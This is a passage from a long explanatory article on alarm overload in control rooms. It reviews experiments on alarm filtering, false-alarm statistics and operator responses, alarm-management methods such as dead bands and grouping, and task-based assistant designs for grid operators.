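The researchers concluded that the crews had adapted. When the text list became too long, operators stopped using it and looked at the panel or the plant diagrams instead. The alarm displays were also well designed, and the simulator offered plenty of other information. That explanation is convincing, but six crews are too few to rule out small effects. A control room with worse displays might leave operators fewer ways to compensate.

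Earlier studies that the report reviews had mixed results. Baker and colleagues tested seven two-person crews in 1985 and found that they detected 81% of events that came early in a scenario but only 51% of those that came late. Removing about half of the alarms hardly helped, but the study also changed the displays, so the effect of the filtering is hard to isolate. Fujita tested nine three-person crews with a system that sorted alarms by importance. It did not help them identify the first fault faster, but they detected a second fault sooner in three of four scenarios. Help would be most useful with the second fault, because a crew busy with the first can easily miss it.

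A more recent experiment cut the number of alarms much further. Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (2021) describes a test with 11 operators from a Canadian ethylene plant. In each scenario a compressor failed, and the operator had to isolate the plant while looking for an open valve that the screen showed as closed. Operators saw about 250 alarms in some scenarios and about five in others. They reported a much lower workload with five, but the plant burned off about the same amount of gas in both cases.

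The researchers counted the gas burned between the first alarm and the moment the operator found the faulty valve, so the result suggests that fewer alarms did not help operators find it much sooner. Automation that cut control actions from about 120 to eight did reduce the gas burned. But the operators knew in advance that a valve would fail. An operator who wasn't expecting it might benefit more from a short list, or might be more likely to believe the screen.

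### Why experts want the extra data

Serious faults are rare, so a sensible operator checks an unlikely alarm against other readings before acting on it. Readings that usually look redundant can reveal a fault when one of them disagrees. At both Three Mile Island and Milford Haven, other instruments could have exposed a misleading valve signal. The operators needed a better view of that data, and removing it would have made the faults even harder to find.

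Expected alarms can be useful too. After a reactor shuts down, many alarms confirm that equipment has responded as it should. One operator in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's experiment said that removing these alarms would make it hard to check the equipment's response. Others wanted to see the order in which alarms had arrived because it helped them work out what had started the disturbance. Some thought it might be better to see every alarm during normal operation and small disturbances.

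In a 1992 experiment by Fink and colleagues, which the report also reviews, fifteen licensed nuclear operators used several alarm displays, including one that hid the alarms that normally follow a shutdown. With that display, they missed half as many unusual alarms as with a typical panel. One operator still objected to it, because the timing of the normal alarms helps a crew understand what is happening.

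Ten of the 12 operators at Halden preferred to keep the less important alarms on a separate list that they could open when needed, rather than have the software delete any alarms completely. They worried mainly that the software might remove something important. They had found no such mistake in the 16 test scenarios, but the software's designers could not have anticipated every possible fault.

### Does supervision dilute attention?

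In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020, revised 2022), Marot, Rozier and colleagues at the French grid company RTE argue that supervision of electricity grids "dilutes the operator's attention" because it leaves operators to organise everything themselves. They draw on psychology to argue that people can mainly focus on one task at a time and can keep only a few chunks of information in mind. They conclude that an assistant should show the operator the most important task with only the information needed for it.

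The claims about memory and focus have good support from experiments, mostly with students. The conclusion about grid operators is less certain, because the paper reports no experiment that compares supervision with anything else. The word "dilutes" also suggests that operators spread their attention evenly over whatever is on the screens, whereas the crews at Halden ignored displays that were no longer useful. The argument is strongest for alarm floods and for searches across several applications, which take up operators' time, and weaker for a reading that operators can ignore until they need it.

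Marot and colleagues also write that supervision was manageable with up to 10 applications, but they cite no study or count in support. In training at AEMO, operators used 10 to 12 of 28 applications heavily. That is close to Marot and colleagues' figure, but it doesn't show that performance gets worse after the tenth application. Ten applications that use the same names and layouts could well be easier to work with than five that don't.

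Marot and colleagues also draw on psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive System 1 thinking and slow, deliberate System 2 thinking. They argue that new operators rely more on System 2 and may concentrate so hard on one problem that they miss new information. Experts can rely more on System 1, which makes them faster but may lead them to overlook something unusual. This is a reasonable description of expertise, and they note that the theory has been useful in studying medical decisions. But it can explain an expert's successes and mistakes equally well, and it gives no estimate of how many alarms or screens are too many.

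The paper also lists seven biases, or common errors of judgement, taken mostly from general psychology. They include information bias, which is looking for information that cannot change what one will do, and anchoring, which is relying too heavily on the first thing one sees. Grid operators are presumably as prone to these biases as anyone else, but the paper gives no evidence of how often they affect control room decisions or that supervision makes them worse.

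A ranked list could itself cause anchoring, because operators may put too much trust in the task at the top. Marot and colleagues expect their design to make anchoring and information bias help the operator, which would work only if the software usually ranks the right task first. They would let operators reorder the list and add their own tasks, partly to correct mistakes in the automatic ranking. But to notice such a mistake, an operator would often need to look at information the list had left out.

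## Why do operators stop responding to alarms?

Operators learn from experience how often alarms are real. If most are false, they may respond slowly, check other readings first or do nothing. People often call this alarm fatigue, especially in hospitals. Even good equipment can produce mostly false alarms, and ignoring some of them can be a sensible use of time, although the term suggests that staff are tired or careless.

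### Why a good detector gives mostly false alarms

The hit rate is the share of real faults for which a detector raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of fault-free checks on which it raises one anyway. The base rate is the share of all checks on which a fault really exists. Suppose a detector has a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and there is a fault on one check in every 1,000. These are the results of 100,000 checks:

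| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No fault | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

The detector catches 99 of 100 faults, but only about 9% of its alarms are real (99 of 1,098). Faults are so rare that even a false alarm on just 1% of fault-free checks produces far more false alarms than real ones.

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer without the table. If h is the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and b the base rate, the chance that an alarm is real is:

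(h × b) / (h × b + f × (1 − b)) = 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.00999) ≈ 0.09

The hit rate is the chance that a fault will trigger an alarm, but an operator who hears an alarm needs to know the chance that there is a fault. Half of these alarms would be real only if engineers cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% or if faults were ten times as common. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often give mostly false warnings.

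The same arithmetic explains why operators check other readings. If a second detector with the same rates also gave an alarm, the chance of a real fault would rise from 9% to 91%. This holds only if the two detectors err independently, so it would not apply to two sensors on the same damaged cable.

### Where to set the limit

Most measurements vary a little even when nothing is wrong, so engineers often can't find a limit that separates every fault from every normal reading. Suppose a healthy bearing runs at about 80 °C and a faulty one at about 90 °C. In both cases the readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 2.15 degrees. An alarm limit of 85 °C then gives the detector in the example above. Moving the limit by two degrees changes the results for 100,000 checks considerably:

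| Alarm limit | Faults missed, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 °C | Fewer than 1 | About 8,100 | 1% |
| 85 °C | 1 | About 1,000 | 9% |
| 87 °C | 8 | About 56 | 62% |

Lowering the limit from 87 to 85 °C catches seven more faults and adds about 940 false alarms. Lowering it again to 83 °C catches about one more fault and adds more than 7,000 false alarms. The second step makes sense only if missing a fault is thousands of times worse than raising a false alarm.

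Designers of safety equipment usually prefer false alarms to misses, and fear of blame also leads them to set limits low. An engineer who chose a limit of 87 °C might have to explain to an accident inquiry why the alarm did not sound. No inquiry follows 7,000 false alarms, each of which takes up a few seconds of an operator's time. Each engineer may also be responsible for only a few alarms and never see how many the operator receives in total.

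A low alarm limit can still be the right choice. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots do a tracking task while watching for conflicts with other aircraft, helped by an imperfect warning system. The pilots did better when the system gave four false alarms for every miss than when it gave equal numbers of both, although they followed its alarms less readily.

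### Crying wolf and matching the odds

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz named the "cry wolf" effect in a 1984 book on false alarms. His earlier work examined how false alarms change people's fear of a frightening event, and later researchers studied what people do at a control desk. Getty and colleagues, for instance, found that people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were real, but slowly when only 25% were, according to Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*.

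Some people ignore alarms about as often as the alarms are false. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) tested alarms that were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real, and about 10% responded to all of the alarms or none.

If 75% of alarms are real and nothing distinguishes them from the false ones, responding to every alarm is right 75% of the time. Matching, which here means responding to a random 75% of alarms, is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Ellerby and Tunney, in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, describe people doing the same in other repeated choices, even though it lowers their total reward.

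Manzey and colleagues tested the effect more fully in four experiments with a total of 256 participants, mostly or entirely students. Participants inspected containers in a simulated chemical plant while doing arithmetic to order supplies. The alarm system always flagged 80% of faulty containers and 40% of sound ones. The researchers varied the share of faulty containers from about 5% to 82%, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were real. The same system therefore seemed anywhere from nearly useless to very trustworthy, depending on the group.

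In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. In the second half, students for whom 10% of alarms were real responded to about 16% of them, while those for whom 70% or 90% were real responded to almost all. Individual students responded differently from one another, even though these averages resemble matching. Of the 35 students whose alarms were real half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 responded to some and three responded to nearly all. All-or-nothing responses were much more common than Bliss and colleagues had found.

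The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared in the second experiment, in which another 80 students could check the container before deciding. A check took about eight seconds and interrupted the arithmetic. Even when 90% of alarms were false, students checked most of them, and no student ignored 90% or more of them. Students in that group made the right decision on 98% of alarms, compared with 82% in the group where 70% of alarms were real, because people who trusted the alarms more checked them less. But checking reduced the amount of work students finished. In the groups where at most half of the alarms were real, they completed about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

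Making each check take about 14 seconds reduced checking only slightly. Adding a third task had a bigger effect, and participants for whom only 10% of alarms were real went back to ignoring most of them. Three of the 12 people in that group ignored more than 90% of their alarms. Control room operators could therefore have the information needed to check an alarm and still develop a cry-wolf problem because they are too busy to look.

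*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined 22 studies in which people used an imperfect aid while doing another task. When a larger share of alarms were real, people followed more alarms without checking and checked fewer. Following without checking became more common than checking when about 70% of alarms were real. The trend fits the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, but the 70% figure is uncertain because only three articles supplied the data on checking alarms.

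### Acting on an alarm and relying on silence

An operator who ignores an alarm may still assume that all is well when it is silent. Joachim Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means taking no action when it doesn't. In the example of 100,000 checks, only 9% of alarms are real, but silence is correct 98,901 times out of 98,902, so an operator could reasonably doubt that detector's alarms and still trust its silence.

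Meyer's idea implies that false alarms should mainly reduce compliance and misses should mainly reduce reliance. Manzey and colleagues' results support this. Students whose system rarely missed a fault trusted its silence however many false alarms it gave. When students could check, though, a few misses made them cautious. As the share of correct silences fell from 98% to 93%, the share of containers they checked without an alarm rose from almost none to about 40%. With the third task, it rose only to about 9%.

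Other experiments found that false alarms affect people's behavior more broadly than misses do. Schuler describes a 2007 flight simulation by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley in which two groups used aids that were right 60% of the time. One aid made only false alarms and the other only misses. The misses affected only reliance, while the false alarms affected both reliance and compliance. The participants were students, and those with the false-alarm aid also did worse at their tracking task than those with no aid. This may be because people notice a false alarm at once but might never learn about a miss.

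People can also respond to warnings they should ignore. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) had students look for a visual signal with the help of a warning light. Some of the warnings carried no useful information, but students kept responding to them throughout the experiment. The warnings were especially hard to ignore when they appeared as part of the display the students were judging. False alarms can therefore teach people to ignore real alarms and also lead them to act on worthless ones.

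### How reliable an aid must be to help

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon tried to find how reliable an automated aid must be before people do better with it than without it. According to *Separation Management*, a 2012 technical note by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They scored performance with the aid as better, worse or not significantly different, and fitted a straight line to the scores. The line crossed from harm to benefit where the aid was right 70% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

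Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter rules for including studies and used the size of each effect instead of a simple score. From 34 comparisons, they estimated the crossing point at 65%, with an interval of 39% to 72%. Only two of their 12 studies showed any harm, and both came from one research group using similar tasks. Without those two studies, the analysis would have had no crossing point. The evidence that more reliable aids help more is much stronger than the evidence for the 70% figure.

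The figure is also easy to misapply, because Wickens and Dixon counted every correct judgement, including correct silence. By that measure, the detector in the example is 99% reliable, far above the threshold, although 91% of its alarms are false. Schuler's crossing point of about 70% is the share of alarms that are real, so its closeness to Wickens and Dixon's figure may be a coincidence. Rein and colleagues looked for a similar threshold in the share of alarms that are real and found no reliable relationship.

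They also applied their threshold to the FAA's conflict probe, software that predicts up to 20 minutes ahead whether aircraft will come too close. The probe passed comfortably when they counted all the aircraft pairs it had correctly not flagged, but failed when they counted none of them. A manufacturer could therefore make almost any alarm system look reliable by counting enough uneventful checks.

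### What working operators do

Most of these experiments used students or other volunteers, who knew that a mistake could not hurt anyone. One of the 12 studies that Rein and colleagues analysed tested certified air traffic controllers. An aid that was right 67% of the time made almost no difference to them, and one that was right 75% of the time helped moderately.

Air traffic control also provides field data that are hard to find for power grids and refineries. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts that warned working controllers of aircraft getting too close. Of these alerts, 47% were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts did not ignore more of the real ones or respond to them more slowly. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

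The controllers could also see the aircraft on radar, so they didn't have to rely on the alert to judge the situation. This resembles the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, where easy checks nearly removed the cry-wolf effect. A refinery operator whose only evidence is one doubtful level sensor is in a worse position. A false-alarm share of 47% is also fairly low compared with some other systems. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en route centres were nuisances. The estimate was based partly on how controllers responded, so it can't be used to tell whether they were ignoring valid alerts. In West African upper airspace, experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air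 traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024).

In 2009, a train in Washington, DC, ran into a stopped train that a faulty track circuit had failed to detect. The control system had alerted dispatchers to faulty circuits, but it produced about 8,000 such alerts a week, too many to investigate. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that so many alarms would have thoroughly desensitised the dispatchers. This was an inference, since nobody had measured how the dispatchers' responses changed as alerts increased.

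The US Food and Drug Administration catalogued 566 hospital deaths linked to ignored alarms between 2005 and 2008. There is no comparable count for control rooms, and the hospital figure does not show how many of those alarms staff had heard and chosen to ignore.

### A lapse or a reasonable policy?

Whether an operator should respond to an alarm depends on how likely it is to be real and how much harm a response would prevent. Suppose a response takes time and effort C and prevents a loss L if the fault is real. If p is the chance that the alarm is real, responding is worthwhile on average when p × L is greater than C. When p is 9%, L has to be more than about 11 times C. A one-minute check is therefore worthwhile if missing a real fault would cause more than about 11 minutes of extra work, and obviously so if it could cause an explosion.

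In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, participants lost two points for missing a fault and two for responding needlessly. When fewer than half the alarms were real, ignoring every alarm was the best way to score, and it left more time for the arithmetic task. The researchers call this rational but note that it isn't safe where misses are much more serious. When an operator is already behind, checking one alarm also delays the response to every other alarm, so a busy operator can have good reason to skip a check that would be worthwhile on a quiet shift.

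The policy becomes dangerous when the base rate changes. During an upset, a fault might be present in one check in ten instead of one in 1,000. The same detector's alarms would then be 92% real instead of 9%, but an operator who had learned to ignore them over months of quiet shifts might keep doing so. At Toledo, the most frequent alarm before the fire looked like a typical nuisance but pointed to the source of the naphtha.

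Operators also have less chance than the students did to learn how reliable their alarms are. Manzey and colleagues gave each participant 100 practice decisions, sounded a buzzer after every mistake, and then showed them a table of the system's true error rates. Operators may never find out whether an alarm they ignored was real, and some faults are so rare that nobody at the plant has seen one. Operators may therefore know that most alarms are false but not which ones are worth checking.

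Ignoring alarms can therefore be reasonable for an operator and still be a serious weakness in the plant. Manzey and colleagues recommend a rule that operators respond every time when they can't check an alarm and missing a real one would be disastrous, as airline pilots must when their collision-avoidance system gives an instruction. Such a rule works only if alarms are rare enough for people to follow it.

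## How far can the problem be solved by reducing and grouping alarms?

Plants and grid companies usually tackle alarm overload by removing alarms that need no response and grouping the rest. Together, the standard methods would cut the 41 new alarms from the busbar fault to about six. It is harder to show that operators then make better decisions, and trials with working operators have given mixed results.

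### From 41 alarms to six

The usual first step is a review called rationalisation, in which engineers and operators ask, for each alarm, what could go wrong, what the operator should do about it and how soon. If nobody can name an action, the signal goes into a log or to another department. According to Chemical Engineering Progress' *Plug Holes in Swiss Cheese Model* (2017), the aim is for operators to believe that every alarm is valid and needs a response.

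After the busbar fault, the six requests for breaker inspections can go straight to the maintenance department, and one alarm can report the loss of voltage on all three phases. The six relay alarms mostly repeat the six breaker alarms, so they can also be removed, but this needs some care because if a relay operates and its breaker stays closed, the relay alarm may be the only sign that the breaker failed. A better rule is to raise an alarm only when a breaker fails to open within a fraction of a second of the relay's command. The review leaves 27 alarms.

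Dead bands and delays reduce chattering. A dead band is a gap between the reading at which an alarm starts and the reading at which it clears. Suppose the overloaded line has a limit of 1,000 megawatts and its load drifts between 985 and 1,010. Without a dead band, a new alarm sounds each time the load passes 1,000. With a dead band of 30 megawatts, the alarm clears only below 970, so it sounds once. A delay makes the software wait before raising an alarm, for instance until the load has been over the limit for 20 seconds. Either method could remove the seven repeats, leaving 20 alarms.

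Both have drawbacks. The dead band keeps an alarm on the list after the load has dropped back within its limit. The delay uses up 20 seconds of the operator's response time, which hardly matters for a transformer that takes an hour to overheat but could matter a great deal for a pressure that becomes dangerous within a minute.

Shelving lets operators hide alarms they already know about. It would hide the three old alarms on the line under maintenance, but none of the 20 new ones. Shelved alarms should return after a set time, and the next shift needs a list of them. Shelving can also hide an alarm that matters, as it did at Toledo.

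Suppression by plant state does some of this automatically. The software keeps a different set of active alarms for each state of the equipment, such as running, starting up or out of service. IOGP (2024), from the oil and gas producers' association, covers how to define these states, the transitions between them, the alarm logic, and limits that adapt to the state. The software would hide the three alarms from a line marked as under maintenance, without anyone shelving them. Once it recognises that the busbar is dead, it can also hide the alarm for lost voltage, which leaves 19 alarms.

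State-based alarm suppression achieves little during a fault, because the fault is unplanned, and helps more when a plant starts up or shuts down. Engineers tend to set alarms for full production, so a change of state can turn nuisance alarms into a flood, as *Examination of Events That Occur during an Alarm Flood* explains. Suppression also depends on the software recording the plant's state correctly. If it records a running pump as stopped, it will hide the low-flow alarm when the operator needs it.

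The last method groups consequences under their probable cause. Two protection alarms and six breaker alarms become one entry for a busbar fault. That entry can also include the two generators that have lost part of their connection to the grid. The five overloads that would follow another line failure also become one entry.

| Method | New alarms removed | New alarms left |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 14 | 27 |
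| Dead bands and delays | 7 | 20 |
| Shelving | 0 (hides three old ones) | 20 |
| Suppression by state | 1 | 19 |
| Grouping by cause | 13 | 6 |

The total falls by 85% to six, well below the usual flood threshold. The remaining entries are the busbar fault, two overloaded lines, two substations with low voltage, and the risk from another failure. Grouping the four neighbouring problems would cut the list to three, but the two lines may need different remedial actions, and the operator would have to open the group to find out. Real faults are also messier than this example because sensors fail and messages go missing.

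### How software finds a common cause

A grouping rule might report a busbar fault, with the related alarms attached, if the busbar protection has operated and every breaker on that busbar has opened within half a second. The software needs an up-to-date map of the grid to apply this rule, because operators can move a line from one busbar to another. It also has to wait for messages that arrive late or out of order. It may miss part of the pattern if it doesn't wait long enough, but after too long a wait the operator has already started reading the separate alarms.

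Programs that apply large sets of such rules are called expert systems. *Intelligent alarm processing in power systems* (Kirschen and Wollenberg, 1992) reviewed those built to give grid operators a clearer description of disturbances. It noted that many so-called intelligent alarm processors were really fault diagnosis systems. Roughly, an alarm processor summarises what has happened, for instance that a busbar is dead and two lines are overloaded, while a fault diagnosis system tries to identify the equipment that failed. A diagnosis is more useful if it is correct, but a wrong one can send a repair crew to the wrong place.

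Some of these systems reached working control rooms. Vale, Machado and colleagues (1997), in *Sparse*, describe a processor that helped operators interpret alarms during incidents such as short circuits and was also meant to limit customers' loss of power. They reported positive results from its use in the field. *Alarm processing in support of operators of power systems* (2005) describes a system with a fast stage that processes messages as they arrive and a slower one that relates them to the layout of the grid. Operators get fewer, more meaningful messages but can still open the originals.

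Later designs use fuzzy logic, which gives a conclusion a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no, so the software can still report a probable busbar fault if one of the six breaker messages is missing. Other designs do part of the analysis at the substation, where the software has measurements that never reach the control centre.

These systems spread slowly. In 1999, *Knowledge based applications in SCADA/EMS*, a report from CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, noted that many of the intelligent applications in control centres were there for testing and development. *Intelligent monitoring of distribution automation* states that few control rooms use rule-based systems because experts have to write and maintain the rules. A company also cannot easily copy another's work, because alarm processing differs completely from one installation to the next, according to CIGRE's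 *Alarm handling techniques*.

Machine learning avoids some of the rule-writing by looking for patterns in alarm logs. Simple versions search for nuisance alarms. ABB's *Intelligent Alarm Management directs operators to critical events* describes software that finds chattering alarms by measuring how long each alarm lasts and how soon it returns. The software also looks for alarm sequences that tend to come before or after a critical event.

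More advanced software classifies alarm floods by comparing a new one with past floods whose causes engineers have identified. A basic measure of similarity is the number of alarms two floods share, divided by the number of different alarms that appear in either. Suppose a new flood has 12 different alarms, a past flood caused by a busbar fault had 15, and nine appear in both. The two floods have 18 different alarms between them, so the similarity is 9/18, or 0.5. If a past flood caused by a transformer fault scores only 0.1, the software suggests a busbar fault. Better methods also compare the order and timing of the alarms.

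The most serious faults are the hardest to classify because they are rare and leave few examples to learn from. Software that always picks the closest match will also mislabel a new kind of fault as a known one. Neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, need retraining whenever a power grid's layout changes, according to *Intelligent monitoring of distribution automation*. The layout can change several times a day as operators switch lines for maintenance, whereas a refinery's pipes stay in place for years.

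### What the alarm counts show

Companies usually report the success of these methods as a percentage. Automation World's *Emerson Helps Romanian Refinery Cut DCS Alarm Volumes by More Than 95%* (August 2026) gives such a figure for Rompetrol Rafinare, which used Emerson's software to reduce nuisance alarms and bring the refinery into line with EEMUA 191. The figure is the vendor's, but a cut of that size is plausible where a few faulty signals produce most of the alarms.

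What such a percentage means depends on the starting point. An operator who had 2,000 alarms a day would be left with 100, or 0.7 every ten minutes, which meets the official targets. An operator who had 20,000 would be left with 1,000, or seven every ten minutes. A total also doesn't show when the remaining alarms arrive. Fixing a chattering sensor can remove thousands of alarms from quiet shifts without making the next flood any shorter.

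Northumbrian Water, in north-east England, leads a newer project called Smart Alarm Management, with £1.6 million from an innovation fund run by Ofwat, the water industry's regulator. The company's operators each handle about 45 alarms an hour, with peaks of 200, according to Softwire's *Reducing alarm overload in water networks with AI and machine learning*. Softwire, which is developing the project's software, compares this with a recommended 30 an hour. EEMUA 191 treats even that rate, five alarms every ten minutes, as likely to be over-demanding.

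The software uses machine learning to rank alarms and group them by cause, so 20 alarms from one event can appear as a single item. Generative AI then adds relevant information from other data and recommends an action. In an early test on Northumbrian Water's data, grouping cut the number of alarms by 75%. At the busiest times, the same cut would reduce 200 alarms an hour to 50, or about eight every ten minutes.

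That test shows that the software can shorten the list, but not how often it grouped unrelated alarms together or whether operators found leaks sooner. By November 2026 the project had completed the tool's technical design and a plan for its AI features, according to Water Online's *Ofwat-Funded Smart Alarm Project Hits Key Milestones*. The expected benefits, such as fewer floods and supply interruptions, are still aims.

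### Do operators do better with fewer alarms?

In an experiment at Halden, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tested several of these methods on 12 volunteer operators from the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland, who had 2 to 18 years of control-room experience. The crews completed 96 runs of 30 to 45 minutes, half with simple disturbances and half with complex ones.

The software cut the number of alarms by about half when it removed status messages, alarms from equipment that wasn't running and alarms that lasted only a moment. To cut them by three-quarters, it also removed "high" alarms once a "very high" alarm had arrived, and alarms that were consequences of known causes. In some runs the removed alarms appeared on separate screens, and in others the operators had to call them up.

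The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's researchers compared five plant readings in each scenario with those from an ideal response, and an expert checked the operators' actions against a prepared list. The researchers also stopped each run three times, blanked the screens and asked operators what had happened, what was happening and what would happen next.

None of the comparisons showed a significant effect on the plant readings. The researchers used a lenient test, accepting results that chance alone would produce up to 10% of the time, so a large effect should have shown up. Scores for operators' actions did differ. Crews averaged 76 with three-quarters of the alarms removed and 68 with half removed, but they did about as well with the full set as with the smallest. The researchers called this puzzling and warned that some of their many comparisons would look significant by chance.

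Operators had better situation awareness early in a scenario when the software hid the less important alarms than when it moved them to separate screens, but worse awareness later in the scenario. Hidden alarms may therefore matter more as a disturbance develops, although no other measure showed that operators were struggling. Several operators said they mainly noticed the benefit of having fewer alarms once the disturbance was over.

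Earlier experiments in the same report also gave little support to a simple rule that fewer alarms are better. In 1982, Marshall found that inexperienced students identified some faults more accurately, but no faster, from a filtered list, though they saw still displays instead of a changing plant. In 1988, Fujita and Sanquist tested three operators, who liked the filtering but performed no better with it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's researchers concluded that no study, including their own, could establish how large a reduction would improve performance.

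Other trials left the number of alarms alone and changed how they appeared. In *Addressing alarm flood situations in the process industries*, Laberge, Bullemer and colleagues (2014) tested 24 certified operators in a simulated control room, comparing the usual alarm list with an alarm tracker that showed alarms as icons along a timeline. Operators responded to more events and gave fewer false responses with the tracker when they followed a set strategy of looking at one equipment area at a time, so the gain came from the display and the strategy together.

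Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays*, by the same four engineers, describes trials with 45 operators at the South African company Sasol. The engineers compared the list with two other displays, one arranged by equipment and a timeline. An average of 110 alarms arrived every ten minutes, and operators had to say where the problem was, which alarms mattered and what had gone wrong. Operators who followed the strategy more closely scored higher on all three displays, and the strategy helped more with the timeline than with the list.

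Many operators, however, went back to their old habits despite two hours of training and left all the equipment areas in view, which turned each new display back into one long list. Some thought they were doing better because they noticed fewer alarms, without realising how many they had missed. In a later three-month pilot in a working control room, all the operators at one desk and half of those at another chose the timeline. Their preference is encouraging, but the Sasol trials show that operators can misjudge which method works best for them.

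Grouping alarms has also had mixed results, helping the students at Louisiana State University but not the working operators. The students improved by about 40% at 20 alarms per ten minutes when the display grouped alarms by priority, according to Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates*.

### The case that good alarm management is enough

Many plants have yet to apply the basic methods properly, and the first improvements are cheap. A log search can find the six alarms that made up almost half of those just before the Toledo fire, without artificial intelligence. Engineers can also check a dead band or a suppression rule line by line and explain it to operators. Operators at Halden worried about alarm systems too complex to understand. Many regulators recognise EEMUA 191 as good practice, and the former British safety inspector who writes Human Factors 101 used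 it as a main reference when assessing oil, gas and chemical plants.

The experiments give this case some support. The results from Louisiana State University students suggest that a plant with fewer than ten alarms per ten minutes may gain little from cutting further, and the crews at Halden coped even with the full set of alarms. More advanced software also needs clean data, since a program that ranks alarms will do worse if half of them are false. Part of the water project's team is therefore writing alarm guidelines based on standards from the oil and gas industry.

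The case is convincing for ordinary shifts at a refinery or chemical plant, but weaker for floods. In 2006, the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, the industry group behind the Sasol trials, found that better alarm settings made floods much smaller but still too large for operators to handle. The Sasol scenarios each had on average only about 30 distinct alarms, so removing every repeat would have cut the total by nearly three-quarters, but the operator would still have faced three times the usual flood threshold.

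### What operators still have to do

Suppression and grouping rules cover only the faults their designers foresaw. Suppose five of the six breakers open after the busbar fault and the sixth sticks. A careless rule would still report a busbar fault and hide the breaker alarms, so the operator might not notice that one was missing. For this reason, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance allows software to hide resulting alarms only when they always follow from the main event. Software can also raise an alarm when an expected signal does not arrive, although this adds alarms to a system that already has too many.

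Even with accurate rules, the operator still has to interpret the six remaining entries. Both overloaded lines may have high priority, because engineers set priorities in advance and can't know which line will have less time left on the day. Lowering the output of one generator might relieve both lines but further reduce the voltage at a nearby substation. The list shows the lines and the substation as separate problems, so the operator has to work out how they affect one another.

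The operator also has to look ahead. A line might be carrying 80% of its limit at four o'clock but be due to exceed that limit at six, when demand rises. A well-designed alarm system stays silent at four because nothing is wrong yet. But if the best remedy is to start a generator that needs 90 minutes to reach full output, the operator has to decide by half past four.

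## How would an assistant turn alarms into tasks?

At four o'clock, a task-based assistant would show a card for the line that is due to exceed its limit at six. The card would give the forecast, the possible remedial actions and the latest time to start each one.

This arrangement is called hypervision, and two papers describe it. Marot and colleagues at the French grid company RTE described the assistant in 2020 and revised their paper in 2022. That year, Marot and a wider group that included people from the Dutch grid company TenneT, the research institute EPRI and Delft University of Technology described the control room around it. Both papers present a vision, and prototypes have followed.

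Under hypervision, software combines information from many applications into ranked tasks on one interface. Operators work through these tasks instead of watching for alarms. They do much of the work in advance because some remedial actions take hours to have an effect.

The 2022 paper compares this change to the one autopilots brought to flying. Pilots used to steer continuously, but now they plan most of the route in advance and adjust it when necessary. Grid operators would likewise plan how to run the grid over the next few hours, and the software would notify them only if events departed from that plan. The comparison is loose, since a pilot chooses the aircraft's course, while a grid operator has to work around the weather, demand and the decisions of power companies.

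### What a task contains

The 2020 paper lists what each task should contain. The table applies that list to the six o'clock overload, with invented details.

| Part of the task | Example |
|---|---|
| Problem | The line will probably reach 106% of its limit at 18:00 |
| Priority | High |
| Time left | 30 minutes to start the generator, 110 minutes to switch a line |
| Cause | Evening demand, with a parallel line out for maintenance until 20:00 |
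| Related events and tasks | A similar overload yesterday; the card for the maintenance work |
| People involved | The operator, the maintenance supervisor, the generator's owner |
| Possible actions and expected effects | Start the generator (line falls to 94%); switch a line at a nearby substation (98%) |
| Decision taken | Empty until the operator chooses |

At a well-run plant, engineers already record the likely cause of each alarm and the right response to it, but they do so months or years in advance. An assistant would base the cause and response in each task on the state of the grid that day, including which lines are out and which generators are available.

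The time left depends on the action. The operator has to start the generator by 16:30, but switching takes only ten minutes and can wait until 17:50. A card with only one deadline would not show this difference.

Marot and colleagues write that operators often get little feedback on what their actions did to the grid. Keeping each decision and its results on the card would help them learn, and the same records could also be used to train software to recommend actions.

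### One card from forecast to review

The 2022 paper describes how a card would develop, and the six o'clock overload can illustrate this. At 16:00 the forecasting software predicts the overload and creates a card with a preliminary diagnosis. At 16:10 a new forecast lowers the expected load from 106% to 104%. The software updates the existing card, so the operator doesn't get a second warning about the same problem.

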